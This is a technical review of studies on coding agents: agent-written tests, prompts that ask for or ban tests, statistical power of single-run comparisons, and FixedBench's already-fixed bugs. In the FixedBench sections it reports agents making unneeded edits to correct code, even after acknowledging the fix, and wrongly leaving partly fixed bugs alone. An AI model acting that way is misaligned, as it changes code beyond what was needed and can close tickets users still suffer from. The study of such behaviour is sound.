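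The selection weakens the observations about behaviour less. Average compliance across the models and plans was 13% lower than on SWE-bench Verified. The DeepSeek models often alternated between reading and patching without reaching validation. Agents also gave up early on writing reproduction tests and checked their patches with the repository's existing tests.

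## Telling agents to write tests, and telling them not to

Liu and colleagues varied whole repair plans. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied only whether an agent writes new test files while it works on an issue. They studied 3,000 runs of six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent's ordinary prompt. They then added 2,000 runs in which four of the models got an extra instruction, either to write a test file or to write none. The models mostly complied. The number of solved tasks hardly changed, but two models used far fewer tokens.

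Chen and colleagues conclude that such tests change the process and the resources it uses more than the outcome. The data on resources are clear, but those on outcomes are less certain because an experiment with one run per prompt can easily miss an effect of several percentage points.

### Six models under the ordinary prompt

GPT-5.2 wrote test files in 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them in about five out of six tasks and solved the most, 74.4%. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them in about three out of five and solved 74.2%. MiniMax M2 wrote them in almost every task and solved 61.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote them in about nine out of ten and solved 60.0%.

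So a model can do well without test files. The files may still help, since the six models differ in many other ways and the weaker ones might do even worse without their tests.

Comparing solved and unsolved tasks within one model avoids this problem, but the two groups then differ in difficulty. An earlier version of the paper, which detected slightly fewer test files (0.6% for GPT-5.2 and 97.4% for Kimi), gives the breakdown. The five models that regularly wrote tests all did so a little more often on the tasks they solved. Chen and colleagues call the rates similar, which is fair for Kimi, whose gap was 0.2 points. DeepSeek's gap was almost 8 points (92.3% against 84.5%), more than chance would usually produce with 300 solved and 200 unsolved tasks. Yet among the runs with test files, the failed ones contained more files and executed them more often (6.5 times per task against 4.9), probably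 because an agent stuck on a hard task keeps trying things.

### What the files contain

These counts depend on the definition of a test. Chen and colleagues search each run's shell commands for new files and count those with typical Python test names, such as names that start with `test_`. If an agent pipes a few lines of Python straight into the interpreter or runs the repository's existing tests, it creates no new test file, so the count misses both. GPT-5.2's 2.4% therefore means that the model rarely saved a test, but it may still have checked its work often.

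Chen and colleagues also separated the assertions in the test files from the prints that reveal a value. For the Django username bug, an assertion would require the validator to reject a name with a trailing newline, and the script would stop with an error as long as the bug existed. A print would display the validator's answer and leave the model to notice that it is wrong. Every model that regularly wrote tests used more prints than assertions. In the earlier version's counts, Claude's files for solved tasks averaged 25 prints and 5 assertions per task, and Kimi's averaged about 21 and 3. In four of the five models, just over 40% of the assertions compared a result with an exact expected value. Most of the other assertions checked something local, such as whether an object has a certain attribute.

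Most of these files are closer to a debugging session, in which the agent looks at a value and decides whether it seems right, than to the check against a known right answer that people probably imagine when they hear that an agent "tested its fix". If the model has misunderstood the issue, it may well misjudge the output in the same way. But printing values is a good way to learn how unfamiliar code behaves, so these scripts may help an agent locate a bug even if they verify little.

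A script that only prints output exits normally whether or not the bug is there, so a harness that requires a script to fail before the fix and pass afterwards couldn't use it.

The number of tests also indicates little about their quality. In the test-writing tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, better models wrote fewer and more precise tests, perhaps partly because the grading penalises superfluous ones.

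### The two added instructions

The team told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had room to write more tests, to write at least one runnable new test file, separate from the repository's own. The models didn't have to write it before the fix, as test-first procedures require. For Kimi and DeepSeek, the team deleted the sentence "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust", banned new test files and scripts, and told the models to handle edge cases by reasoning and reading the code.

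| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Newly solved | Newly failed | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write a test | 359 | 359 | 27 | 27 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write a test | 371 | 366 | 17 | 22 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 317 | 304 | 43 | 56 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | write no tests | 300 | 291 | at least 40 | at least 49 | −32.9% |

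Depending on the model, behaviour switched in the requested direction on 36.8% to 93.2% of the tasks. The low figure, Gemini's, probably understates how well it followed the instruction, because it already wrote test files for most tasks and could switch only on the rest. In the earlier version's count, it added a test file on 185 of the 192 tasks where it had written none. Devstral-small, by contrast, kept its own order of work when Liu and colleagues moved reproduction to after the patch. Writing or omitting a file may be an easier request to follow than working in an unfamiliar order.

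mini-SWE-agent's standard prompt also recommends a reproduction script, but Chen and colleagues mention only that they deleted the sentence about edge cases. Kimi and DeepSeek therefore probably received a prompt that recommended a script in one place and forbade it in another. The paper doesn't discuss this possible conflict.

Because the same standard text includes testing advice, the baseline may not show how the models behave without it. Chen and colleagues treat the baseline behaviour as native to the models because nothing in the harness enforces the advice, but the advice may partly explain Kimi's 97.6%. Testing this would require a condition that removes the advice without adding a ban, which the study does not include.

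### Counting only the tasks that changed

GPT-5.2 solved 332 tasks under both prompts and failed 114 under both. These 446 tasks don't show which prompt is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 54, which GPT-5.2 solved under just one prompt. If the instruction makes no difference, each of those 54 was equally likely to be solved under either prompt. GPT-5.2 solved 27 under each.

Kimi makes a better example. Write b for the 43 tasks it gained and c for the 56 it lost. The simple version of the test computes

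χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 13² / 99 ≈ 1.71

and calls the difference significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. The exact version, which Chen and colleagues use, works directly with the coin tosses. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of generated analytics code, writes it out in full. For Kimi it comes to

p = 2 · P(X ≤ 43), with X ~ Binomial(99, ½)

which is about 0.23, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven almost one time in four. Gemini's 17 to 22 gives a p-value of about 0.52.

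The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a variant called mid-p, which gives half weight to the exact split observed. Kimi's p-value then drops to about 0.19, so the choice of version doesn't change the conclusion here. Chen and colleagues also correct for having run four tests, which raises the p-values, but none of the four differences is significant even without the correction.

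Most of the individual changes are probably ordinary variation between runs rather than effects of the instruction. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, two identical runs of GPT-5 mini differed on 64 tasks on average, so 54 changes is unremarkable. The earlier version's counts also contain a rough control group, the 175 tasks where GPT-5.2 wrote no test file under either prompt. The outcome changed on 10% of those tasks, compared with 11% of the 322 tasks where it started writing a test file.

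With so many random changes, it is easy to find a subgroup with a striking result. In the earlier count, DeepSeek stopped writing test files on 376 tasks. It newly failed 49 of these and newly solved 29, a split that on its own has a p-value of about 0.03. But on the remaining 124 tasks, it newly solved 11 more than it newly failed. The 376 tasks were grouped after the fact, because the model wrote a test in one run and not in the other, and how a run is going may influence whether the model writes a test. The experimenters controlled only the prompt, so the prompt's effect should be estimated from all 500 tasks.

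Chen and colleagues also looked for issues on which tests might matter. They listed the tasks that GPT-5.2 or Gemini newly solved when it started writing a test, and the tasks that Kimi or DeepSeek newly failed when it stopped. Eight issues were on both lists, mostly small correctness bugs with a clear trigger. The team rightly presents this as exploratory, because chance alone could produce an overlap of that size. The first list has at most 27 issues and the second at most 91. Lists of those sizes drawn at random from all 500 tasks would share about five issues, or about twelve if only some 200 tasks are close enough to the model's limit for their results to change between runs.

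### The smallest effect one run can find

A p-value doesn't say how large the effect might be. A confidence interval does. Kimi's score fell by 13 tasks out of 500, or 2.6 points, and the standard error of that difference is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √98.7 / 500 ≈ 2.0 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −6.5 to +1.3 points. If researchers repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. The data are therefore compatible with a ban that lowers Kimi's score by six points and with one that raises it slightly. "No significant difference" means only that the interval contains zero. GPT-5.2 had exactly the same total under both prompts, but its interval still runs from −2.9 to +2.9 points.

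One can also work out what size of effect an experiment would be likely to reveal. The minimum detectable effect is the true difference that would produce a significant result 80% of the time, the level that many researchers treat as a minimum, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). For paired results it is approximately

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(d / n)

where d is the share of tasks whose outcome changes, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. With Kimi's 99 changed tasks, d is 0.198 and the result is 5.6 points. Gemini changed on only 39 tasks, so the same calculation gives 3.5 points for it, and GPT-5.2 is in between at 4.1.

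This number is larger than the threshold of significance, and *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which uses the same formula for video models, warns against confusing the two. With 99 changed tasks, the exact test gives a significant result at a split of 39 to 60, a difference of 4.2 points. If the true effect were 4.2 points, the observed difference would fall below that threshold by chance about half the time, so only a larger effect would be detected reliably. If the ban really lowered Kimi's score by 2.6 points, an experiment of this size would detect the drop only about one time in four.

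Repeated runs give a similar estimate of the noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of twelve configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the median standard deviation of a run's score was 1.5 points. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, close to the 2.0 calculated from Kimi's changed tasks. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words, didn't reduce the variation.

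More runs would help. For a difference Δ and a standard deviation σ between runs, the number of runs needed per prompt is

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ)²

Using the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per prompt, and detecting 1 point takes 36. By the same formula, detecting Kimi's difference of 2.6 points takes 6. Chen and colleagues report about $1,600 in API costs for all their experiments, so most labs should be able to afford six runs per prompt for one or two models.

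Repeating the runs can't remove all the uncertainty, since a different 500 tasks might have favoured the other prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "data noise" from the "prediction noise" of a model that answers differently each time. Averaging over runs reduces only the prediction noise. In a comparison of closely related models on SWE-bench Verified, Wang found that the data noise was only about a sixth of the prediction noise. One model under two similar prompts should be an even closer pair, so most of the uncertainty in Chen and colleagues' outcomes is probably prediction noise that more runs could reduce.

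Pairing the runs already makes a comparison more efficient. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paired test typically needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired comparison. But in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues, who are not the team behind the eight plans, applied the exact McNemar test, which is also paired, to the 30 best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. They point out that this doesn't make the entries equal.

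Anyone arguing that a prompt has no important effect has to say beforehand how large an effect would be important. If an operator had decided that a change of 3 points in either direction was too small to matter, GPT-5.2's interval would support ignoring the effect, but Kimi's wouldn't. The two models together solved 22 fewer tasks with the ban in 1,000 pairs of runs. That difference is at most 1.6 standard errors below zero, which suggests a small loss but doesn't establish one.

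### Old baselines and new runs

The interval also assumes that only the prompt differed between runs. But the runs used different releases of mini-SWE-agent, and some requests reached the models through different API routes. The six baseline scores match the public leaderboard to the decimal, so the baseline runs are presumably the leaderboard's own, made before the team changed the prompts.

Such differences can matter more than the effects being measured. *Coding Agents Have Converged* lists five cases where a team submitted the same harness with the same model more than once. The best and worst submissions differed by a median of 27 tasks, twice Kimi's loss. Some of those teams had probably improved their harness between submissions, so a minor release of mini-SWE-agent may well change the result by less. But a new release could hide a real loss as easily as it could create a false one.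 Running the ordinary prompt again alongside the changed one would remove this doubt.

The study also can't show whether Kimi would gain from more tests or GPT-5.2 would do worse under a ban, because no model received both instructions. GPT-5.2 wrote hardly any test files anyway, so a ban on inline checks might have affected it much more than a ban on test files. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini did much worse under a plan without validation, which would fit with Chen and colleagues' result if models can validate well without saving a file. Contamination may also hide a benefit of testing, since GPT-5.2 was among the models that reproduced SWE-bench fixes from memory in OpenAI's audit.

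### What the tests cost

The effects on model calls and input tokens are large enough to remain convincing despite most of these objections. Kimi made 46.8 model calls per task under the ordinary prompt and 30.3 under the ban, a drop of 35%. Its input tokens fell by 49%, from about 668,000 to 341,000 per task. Input tokens fell by a larger percentage than calls because a shorter run also has less history to resend. DeepSeek made 24% fewer calls and used 33% fewer input tokens.

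GPT-5.2, by contrast, made about one more call per task and wrote 20% more output when asked for a test file, but didn't solve more tasks. Its input also grew, with a 95% interval of about 4,000 to 40,000 extra tokens per task. Gemini's resource use didn't change measurably, which makes sense because it already wrote test files in most of its runs.

With the ban, Kimi used about 164 million fewer input tokens over 500 tasks and solved 13 fewer of them. If the ban caused that whole loss, allowing test files took about 12.6 million extra input tokens for each additional task solved, compared with a baseline average of about 1.05 million per solved task. At the pessimistic end of the interval, with 32 tasks lost, the figure would still be about 5 million. An operator can compare the cost of those tokens with the cost of having an engineer fix the bug by hand.

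## Reproduce before fixing, when the bug is already fixed

The experiments so far used tasks in which the code had a bug. But engineers also try to reproduce a bug to find out whether it still needs fixing, and a benchmark in which every task needs a patch can't measure that use of reproduction.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug before fixing it made no difference to one model and made another worse. Adding a line about what to do if the bug no longer appeared helped both models a lot, but it also made them more likely to leave broken code unfixed.

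### Two hundred tasks with nothing to fix

The FixedBench benchmark consists of 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the human-written fix already in place. The agent receives the original issue text and should change no code. It may still add tests or edit comments and documentation, because a filter removes those lines from the patch before grading. A run fails if any other change remains, and the correct abstention rate is the share of runs that pass.

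The agent could easily have checked whether the bug still existed, because the latest commit in the repository's history contained the fix and the code was ready to run. Yet with only the issue text as a prompt, the five models made unneeded changes in 35% to 65% of runs. Gloaguen and colleagues call this action bias, a tendency to act when doing nothing would be right. In an example ETH Zurich published from an earlier round of the work, GPT-5.4 mini edited Django's PostgreSQL client before running the relevant test, then submitted the change anyway.

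The grading is strict, since an edit counts as a failure even if it breaks nothing. But such edits often do change how the program behaves. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took successful patches by 18 newer models on ordinary tasks, reverted one block at a time and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the code blocks in an average patch weren't needed to pass the tests, and 89% of the unneeded blocks that they probed changed the program's behaviour. Developers' own patches contained slightly more unneeded code by this measure, though a stricter check reversed the order. So agents don't clearly over-edit more than people do when there is a bug to fix.

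### Four prompts

Gloaguen and colleagues compared four versions of the task message:

- **Issue:** the issue text alone.
- **Edit:** the issue text after a request to edit the codebase to address it.
- **Reproduce:** the issue text, then an instruction to reproduce the issue, fix it and confirm that the reproduction no longer works.
- **Abstain or fix:** the same steps with a condition between them, "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes."

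They ran all four with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. They also measured resolution rates with the same prompts on ordinary tasks, where the bug was still there.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6: correct abstention | Sonnet 4.6: ordinary bugs solved | GPT-5.4 mini: correct abstention | GPT-5.4 mini: ordinary bugs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 65.0% | 72.0% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| Edit | 56.5% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 69.0% |
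| Reproduce | 65.5% | 71.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Abstain or fix | 80.5% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 65.5% |

Unlike the small differences in the test-writing experiment, the gains from "abstain or fix" are large enough to detect with one run per prompt. Sonnet's gain over the plain issue text is 31 tasks. Even if the model never failed the same task under both prompts, which is the least favourable case for McNemar's test, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 250 times.

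But the Reproduce prompt's second step is "Then fix the issue", with no exception, so an agent that follows it literally has to change something. The prompt combines a step that should help with an order that probably hurts, since the Edit prompt, which adds only a request to edit, lowered GPT-5.4 mini's rate by 24 points. The experiment therefore shows only that reproducing a bug doesn't help much when the prompt orders a fix whatever the result. A fifth prompt, with the condition but without the reproduction step, would show how much each part contributes.

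The earlier round used 235 tasks, more than half of them from less well-known repositories. On these tasks, GPT-5.4 mini abstained correctly in 24% of runs by default, 30% when told to reproduce first, and 77% when abstaining was an explicit option. The drop under the Reproduce prompt in the later round may therefore depend on the tasks, but the large gain from making abstention an explicit option appeared in both rounds.

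The "abstain or fix" instruction also helped in harder conditions. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the repository's history and left the agent to install the required packages, the rate of correct abstention under the plain issue text fell to 50.0% for Sonnet and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. With "abstain or fix", the rates were 72.9% and 85.0%. Supplying a correct test for the fixed bug helped less, raising the rates under the plain issue text to 72.7% and 70.0% in the easy conditions.

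### What the ordinary benchmark missed

Across the four prompts, Sonnet's resolution rate on ordinary tasks varied by 2.5 points and its correct abstention rate by 24 points. For GPT-5.4 mini, the Edit prompt had the highest resolution rate and the lowest abstention rate. A team that chose its prompt by SWE-bench score would have picked the one that led this model to edit already correct code most often. Ordinary tasks always need a patch, so the benchmark never penalises a prompt for pushing the agent to edit.

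An instruction that seems to have no effect on SWE-bench may therefore matter a lot for work that SWE-bench doesn't include. This may also be true of Chen and colleagues' test-writing instructions, but nobody has built a task that would show it.

Gloaguen and colleagues also conclude that their prompts don't make agents worse at fixing genuine bugs, but the data can't rule out a modest loss. If outcomes differ between prompts on 10% to 20% of tasks, as they did for most models in the test-writing experiment, a comparison on 200 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 9 percentage points or more.

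### From noticing to stopping

To find out why the prompts led to different results, the team read 50 of Sonnet's trajectories, defined ten behaviours, such as checking the git history or reproducing the bug before an edit, and had GPT-5.4 label the rest. Under the plain issue text, the agent checked the history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly abstained and in 31.4% of the runs where it made unneeded edits. It reproduced the bug, or tried to, before any edit in 49.2% of the former and 30.0% of the latter.

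The most informative label is whether the agent acknowledged that the bug was already fixed. The published percentages convert into counts out of 200 runs:

| Prompt | Acknowledged the fix | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | 136 | 130 |
| Reproduce | 159 | 131 |
| Abstain or fix | 162 | 161 |

The instruction to reproduce improved the diagnosis. The agent acknowledged the fix in 23 more runs than under the plain issue text, but it abstained in only one more. In at least 28 runs, it acknowledged that the bug was gone and changed the code anyway. With the added condition, it acknowledged the fix in almost the same number of runs but abstained in 30 more.

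Gloaguen and colleagues describe agents as feeling compelled to edit even after realising that the issue is resolved. That description fits runs with the Reproduce prompt better than runs with the plain issue text. With the plain issue text, agents made unneeded edits in 70 runs but acknowledged that the issue was resolved in only 18 of them. In the other 52, the agent apparently never found out that the bug was gone.

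### How far to trust the model judge

These counts depend on GPT-5.4's labels. Liu and colleagues could sort commands into phases with fixed rules, but no single command shows that an agent has recognised an existing fix, so a person or model has to read the run. Gloaguen and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's labels with human labels on 50 runs. The model's precision was 80.5%, meaning that people agreed with about four in five of the behaviours it reported. Its recall was 75.0%, so it missed a quarter of the behaviours people had found.

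That accuracy is good enough for large contrasts. Under "abstain or fix", the agent reproduced the bug before editing in 81.5% of runs, compared with 42.5% under the plain issue text, and labelling errors are unlikely to explain the 39-point gap. It is less certain that the acknowledgment counts, 159 and 162, are really so close, because all 50 checked runs used the Edit prompt and the accuracy figures are averages over all the labels. The judge also saw how each run ended, so it may have been more likely to report an acknowledgment when no edit followed.

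In the condition without git history, the judge still labeled 60.7% of the runs that correctly abstained under "abstain or fix" as having checked the history. Either the label includes failed attempts to check, or many of these labels are wrong.

Other teams have had mixed results with model judges. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found high agreement between GPT-5.5 and three annotators on the purpose of each action and the stage at which a run failed, across 200 trajectories. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a smaller model labelled vaguer categories. Its kappa with a human annotator was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, on only 56 steps. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports strong agreement on whether an agent had read certain files, but weaker agreement on whether it had followed its instructions. The second question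 is harder because the judge must track every action through a long log, as it must when scoring compliance with a workflow.

Using a second model as a check is cheaper than using people, but it provides less assurance. Goel and colleagues had two models label the role of each of 10,000 steps, and the models' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.69. Two models can also make the same mistake.

### Bugs that someone has only partly fixed

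Gloaguen and colleagues also tested for the opposite error, abstaining when the code still needs a change. They had a weak model, GPT-5 nano, attempt the original tasks and kept 150 patches that failed the tests. They then applied each faulty patch and gave the agent the issue.

With the plain issue text, Sonnet wrongly abstained on 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini on 77.3%. With the "abstain or fix" prompt, the rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Sonnet solved 8.7% of the tasks with the plain issue text and 6.0% with "abstain or fix", while GPT-5.4 mini solved 5.3% and 2.9%. The tasks were hard, but without the faulty patch Sonnet solved 27.3% of them and GPT-5.4 mini 24.4%.

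Under the plain issue text, both models left the code alone more often when it was still broken than when it was correct. Action bias alone doesn't predict this. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the agents can't reliably tell a good fix from a bad one. They may just look for signs that somebody has dealt with the issue. When the latest commit contained a real fix, checking the git history was a good predictor that an agent would correctly leave the code alone, but a faulty fix could leave a similar-looking commit.

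The better prompt therefore seems to make agents more willing to abstain in general, without making them better at judging when to do so. A paired score would show this. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks for tool-using agents, mostly outside coding, in which a small change turns a task the agent should carry out into one it should decline. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't score above 25% on average. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%.

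FixedBench has no such pairs, but its results allow a rough estimate if we assume that correct behaviour on the two kinds of task is independent. Sonnet would leave the correct code alone and edit the faulty code in 19% of pairs with the plain issue text and in 15% with "abstain or fix". For GPT-5.4 mini the figures would be 14% and 6%. By this measure, the supposedly better "abstain or fix" prompt does worse than the plain issue text, and both do worse than deciding whether to edit by coin toss.

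### Which prompt suits which tickets

An operator has to choose a prompt for a whole queue of tickets. The following table gives the expected results per 100 tickets of each kind.

| Per 100 tickets | Sonnet 4.6, issue | Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | GPT-5.4 mini, issue | GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already fixed: unneeded edits | 35.0 | 19.5 | 39.5 | 11.5 |
| Partly fixed: wrongly left alone | 70.7 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 93.6 |
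| Partly fixed: solved | 8.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.9 |

For Sonnet, "abstain or fix" prevents 15.5 unneeded edits per 100 fixed tickets and adds 10.6 wrong abstentions per 100 partly fixed ones. If both errors are equally bad, total errors fall from about 39 to 26 in a queue of 90 fixed and 10 partly fixed tickets, but rise from 60 to 63 in a queue of 30 fixed and 70 partly fixed. On the same assumption, the two prompts break even at about 1.5 partly fixed tickets for every fixed one, or 1.7 for GPT-5.4 mini.

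A wrong abstention may be worse than an unneeded edit, because it can close a ticket while users still have the bug. If it is five times as bad, the prompt is worth using with Sonnet only when there are at least 3.4 already fixed tickets for every partly fixed one. But most edits to partly fixed code didn't solve the problem anyway. The prompt looks much better if we count only lost solutions, since Sonnet then solves 2.7 fewer per 100 partly fixed tickets.

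Most queues also contain ordinary bugs, so a small drop in the resolution rate could outweigh the benefit. If 90 of 100 tickets are ordinary bugs and 10 are already fixed, "abstain or fix" prevents about 1.6 unneeded edits by Sonnet. A 2-point drop in the resolution rate, too small for this experiment to detect, would mean 1.8 fewer fixes. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 estimate by Cavalcanti and colleagues that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports, but a duplicate may well describe a bug that is still open, so operators would have to count the already-fixed bugs in their own queues.

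### Is training the cause?

Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to extra high with the plain issue text did not significantly improve correct abstention, which went from 61.5% to 65.8%. The main results give 60.5% for what appears to be the same extra-high setting. That is a 5.3-point difference between the two extra-high measurements, larger than the 4.3-point increase from low to extra high.

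Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that action bias comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that always require a change, but they did not train a model to test this. Some published training recipes do have this feature. *SWE-Master* (2026) gives a reward only if the patch passes all the tests, including some that fail on the original code, so an empty patch never earns a reward. In *SWE-Ladder* (2026), an agent that chooses to finish without solving the task loses 0.2 points if it made no edit, but nothing if its edit was wrong. The recipes used for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini may differ.

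Training can change how much a model edits. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) trained a small model to repair short functions, rewarding it for passing the tests and penalizing edits larger than necessary. The model's excess edit distance, a measure of unneeded change from 0 to 1, was 0.050, compared with 0.189 when they rewarded only correctness. But all their tasks needed a fix, so this isn't evidence about whether a model will abstain from editing when the bug is already fixed.

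*Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* (Seven, 2026) argues that the earlier round had cause and effect backwards. In Seven's account, an instruction to fix a bug implies that there is one, and changing the instruction let the model use an ability it already had. He is right that the ability to stop was there, but this doesn't conflict with the training explanation, since training may be why models assume the bug exists. The partly fixed tasks are a bigger problem for both accounts. A model that edits because of its training, or because the issue implies a bug, should also have edited the faulty patches, but the models mostly didn't.

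A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same bugs and give one copy additional tasks where the correct answer is an empty patch. Those tasks would need to be mixed with others where the bug is only partly fixed, or the model might learn to submit an empty patch whenever it sees a recent fix.

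## Test-driven procedures: written instructions, test information and enforced steps

In test-driven development, developers write each test before the code that has to pass it. They work in a short cycle called red, green, refactor. They write a test for behaviour that the program lacks and run it to see it fail (red), write just enough code to make it pass (green), and then tidy the code while checking that all the tests still pass (refactor). The reproduce-and-fix workflows in agents' prompts resemble the first two steps.

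Seeing the test fail matters as much as writing it early. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 publications, points out that preparing a test first doesn't show that anyone observed a relevant failure. It also distinguishes procedures requested in a prompt from those enforced by software. A third kind of help, between these two, is to tell the agent which existing tests its change might break.

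### One hundred tasks under three prompts

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, compared a plain prompt, a prompt with instructions to write tests first and then implement, and a prompt that added a map of the affected tests to those instructions. They ran Qwen3-Coder 30B on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. To fit the model on consumer hardware, they compressed it to 4 bits per weight and limited its context to 32,000 tokens.

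To build the map, their tool parses the repository and links tests to the code they exercise, directly or through calls and imports. Each link gets a score:

score = 0.7 · w + 0.3 · c

Here w is a weight for the kind of link, and c is the confidence in the link. A test that exercises the changed code directly has w = 0.95 and c = 1, which gives 0.965. A test that merely imports the changed file has w = 0.5 and c = 0.45, which gives 0.485. The tool writes the mappings to a text file, and the agent searches that file for the source files it has edited.

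| | Plain prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Existing tests run on those patches | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of existing tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

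The instructions left the number of solved tasks unchanged, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment on writing tests, but broken tests rose by 42%. Alonso and colleagues call this the "TDD prompting paradox". They conclude that small models need information about which tests to check, and that instructions on how to do test-driven development can backfire.

### Five tasks decide the regression rate

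The paper lists the broken tests for five severe cases, and subtracting these from the totals gives the last row below.

| Task | Existing tests | Plain prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| astropy-13977 | 322 | 322 | 4 | 12 |
| astropy-8872 | 80 | 80 | 80 | no patch |
| django-13089 | 352 | 4 | 352 | no patch |
| django-11532 | 148 | no patch | 148 | no patch |
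| django-11299 | 103 | no patch | 103 | no patch |
| All other tasks | – | 156 | 112 | 143 |

Four tasks in which every test failed account for 683 of the 799 failures under the test-first instructions. The agent submitted nothing on two of these tasks with the plain prompt and on all four with the map, so it could not break any tests there. Most of the map's advantage over the plain prompt comes from one task, astropy-13977, where the agent broke 12 tests with the map and 322 with the plain prompt.

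Across all the other tasks, the agent with test-first instructions broke the fewest tests. Its regression rate was 1.59%, compared with 1.74% with the map and 1.84% with the plain prompt. These rates show that the paradox depends on a handful of patches, in an experiment with one run per prompt. They aren't better estimates than the published rates, because they exclude tasks based on the tasks' results.

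The choice of metric therefore decides the conclusion. Let nᵢ be the number of existing tests run on patch i, fᵢ the number that the patch broke, and N the number of patches. Three reasonable regression rates are:

- **Pooled over tests:** Σfᵢ / Σnᵢ
- **Per patch:** (number of patches with fᵢ > 0) / N
- **Averaged over patches:** (1/N) · Σ(fᵢ / nᵢ)

Alonso and colleagues treat the pooled rate as primary because breaking 322 tests is worse than breaking one. That is reasonable if nobody reviews the patch before it goes live. But one syntax error in a file that every test imports can break a whole suite, and such a patch is the easiest to catch. In the pooled rate, that error counts 352 times in one task and 80 times in another because the suites differ in size.

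The per-patch rate ignores severity and is similar for the three prompts: 26 of 86 patches caused a regression under the plain prompt, 25 of 75 with the instructions and 25 of 74 with the map. Averaging over patches is a compromise, since it counts a total failure as 1 whatever the size of the suite. The published figures aren't enough to calculate this average, but total failures alone contribute 3.5 percentage points under the plain prompt, 6.7 with the instructions and 1.4 with the map. The order is the same as in the pooled rate, but these contributions come from only three, five and one patches, respectively.

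*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) uses the averaged rate in a pilot with Claude Code on five SWE-bench tasks. The agent broke 15% of existing tests on average and passed 80% of all hidden tests, but solved only one task.

In Alonso and colleagues' experiment, no patch both fixed its issue and broke an existing test, so the regression rate only measures the damage done by patches that did not fix their issue. Regressions matter more when an agent keeps working on the same code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) followed ten models through 280 chains of successive requests, up to the twentieth request in each. Model judges classified 44% of first failures as regressions. Most of the protected tests that broke had come with an earlier request in the same chain, so the agents were mostly breaking features they had built themselves.

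### Explanations for the paradox

Alonso and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions pushed useful code out of the model's context, but the difference in length seems too small for that. The test-first prompt had 119 lines and the plain one 49, and the 70 extra lines probably come to roughly a thousand tokens, about 3% of the context. Their results on length are also inconsistent. In one check, cutting a prompt from 119 lines to 49 lowered the resolution rate from 30% to 20%, but in the main comparison, prompts of those same lengths both reached 31%.

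They also suggest that the instructions led the agent to attempt larger changes without knowing which tests those changes might break. That could be true, but their evidence is the number of total failures, five against three.

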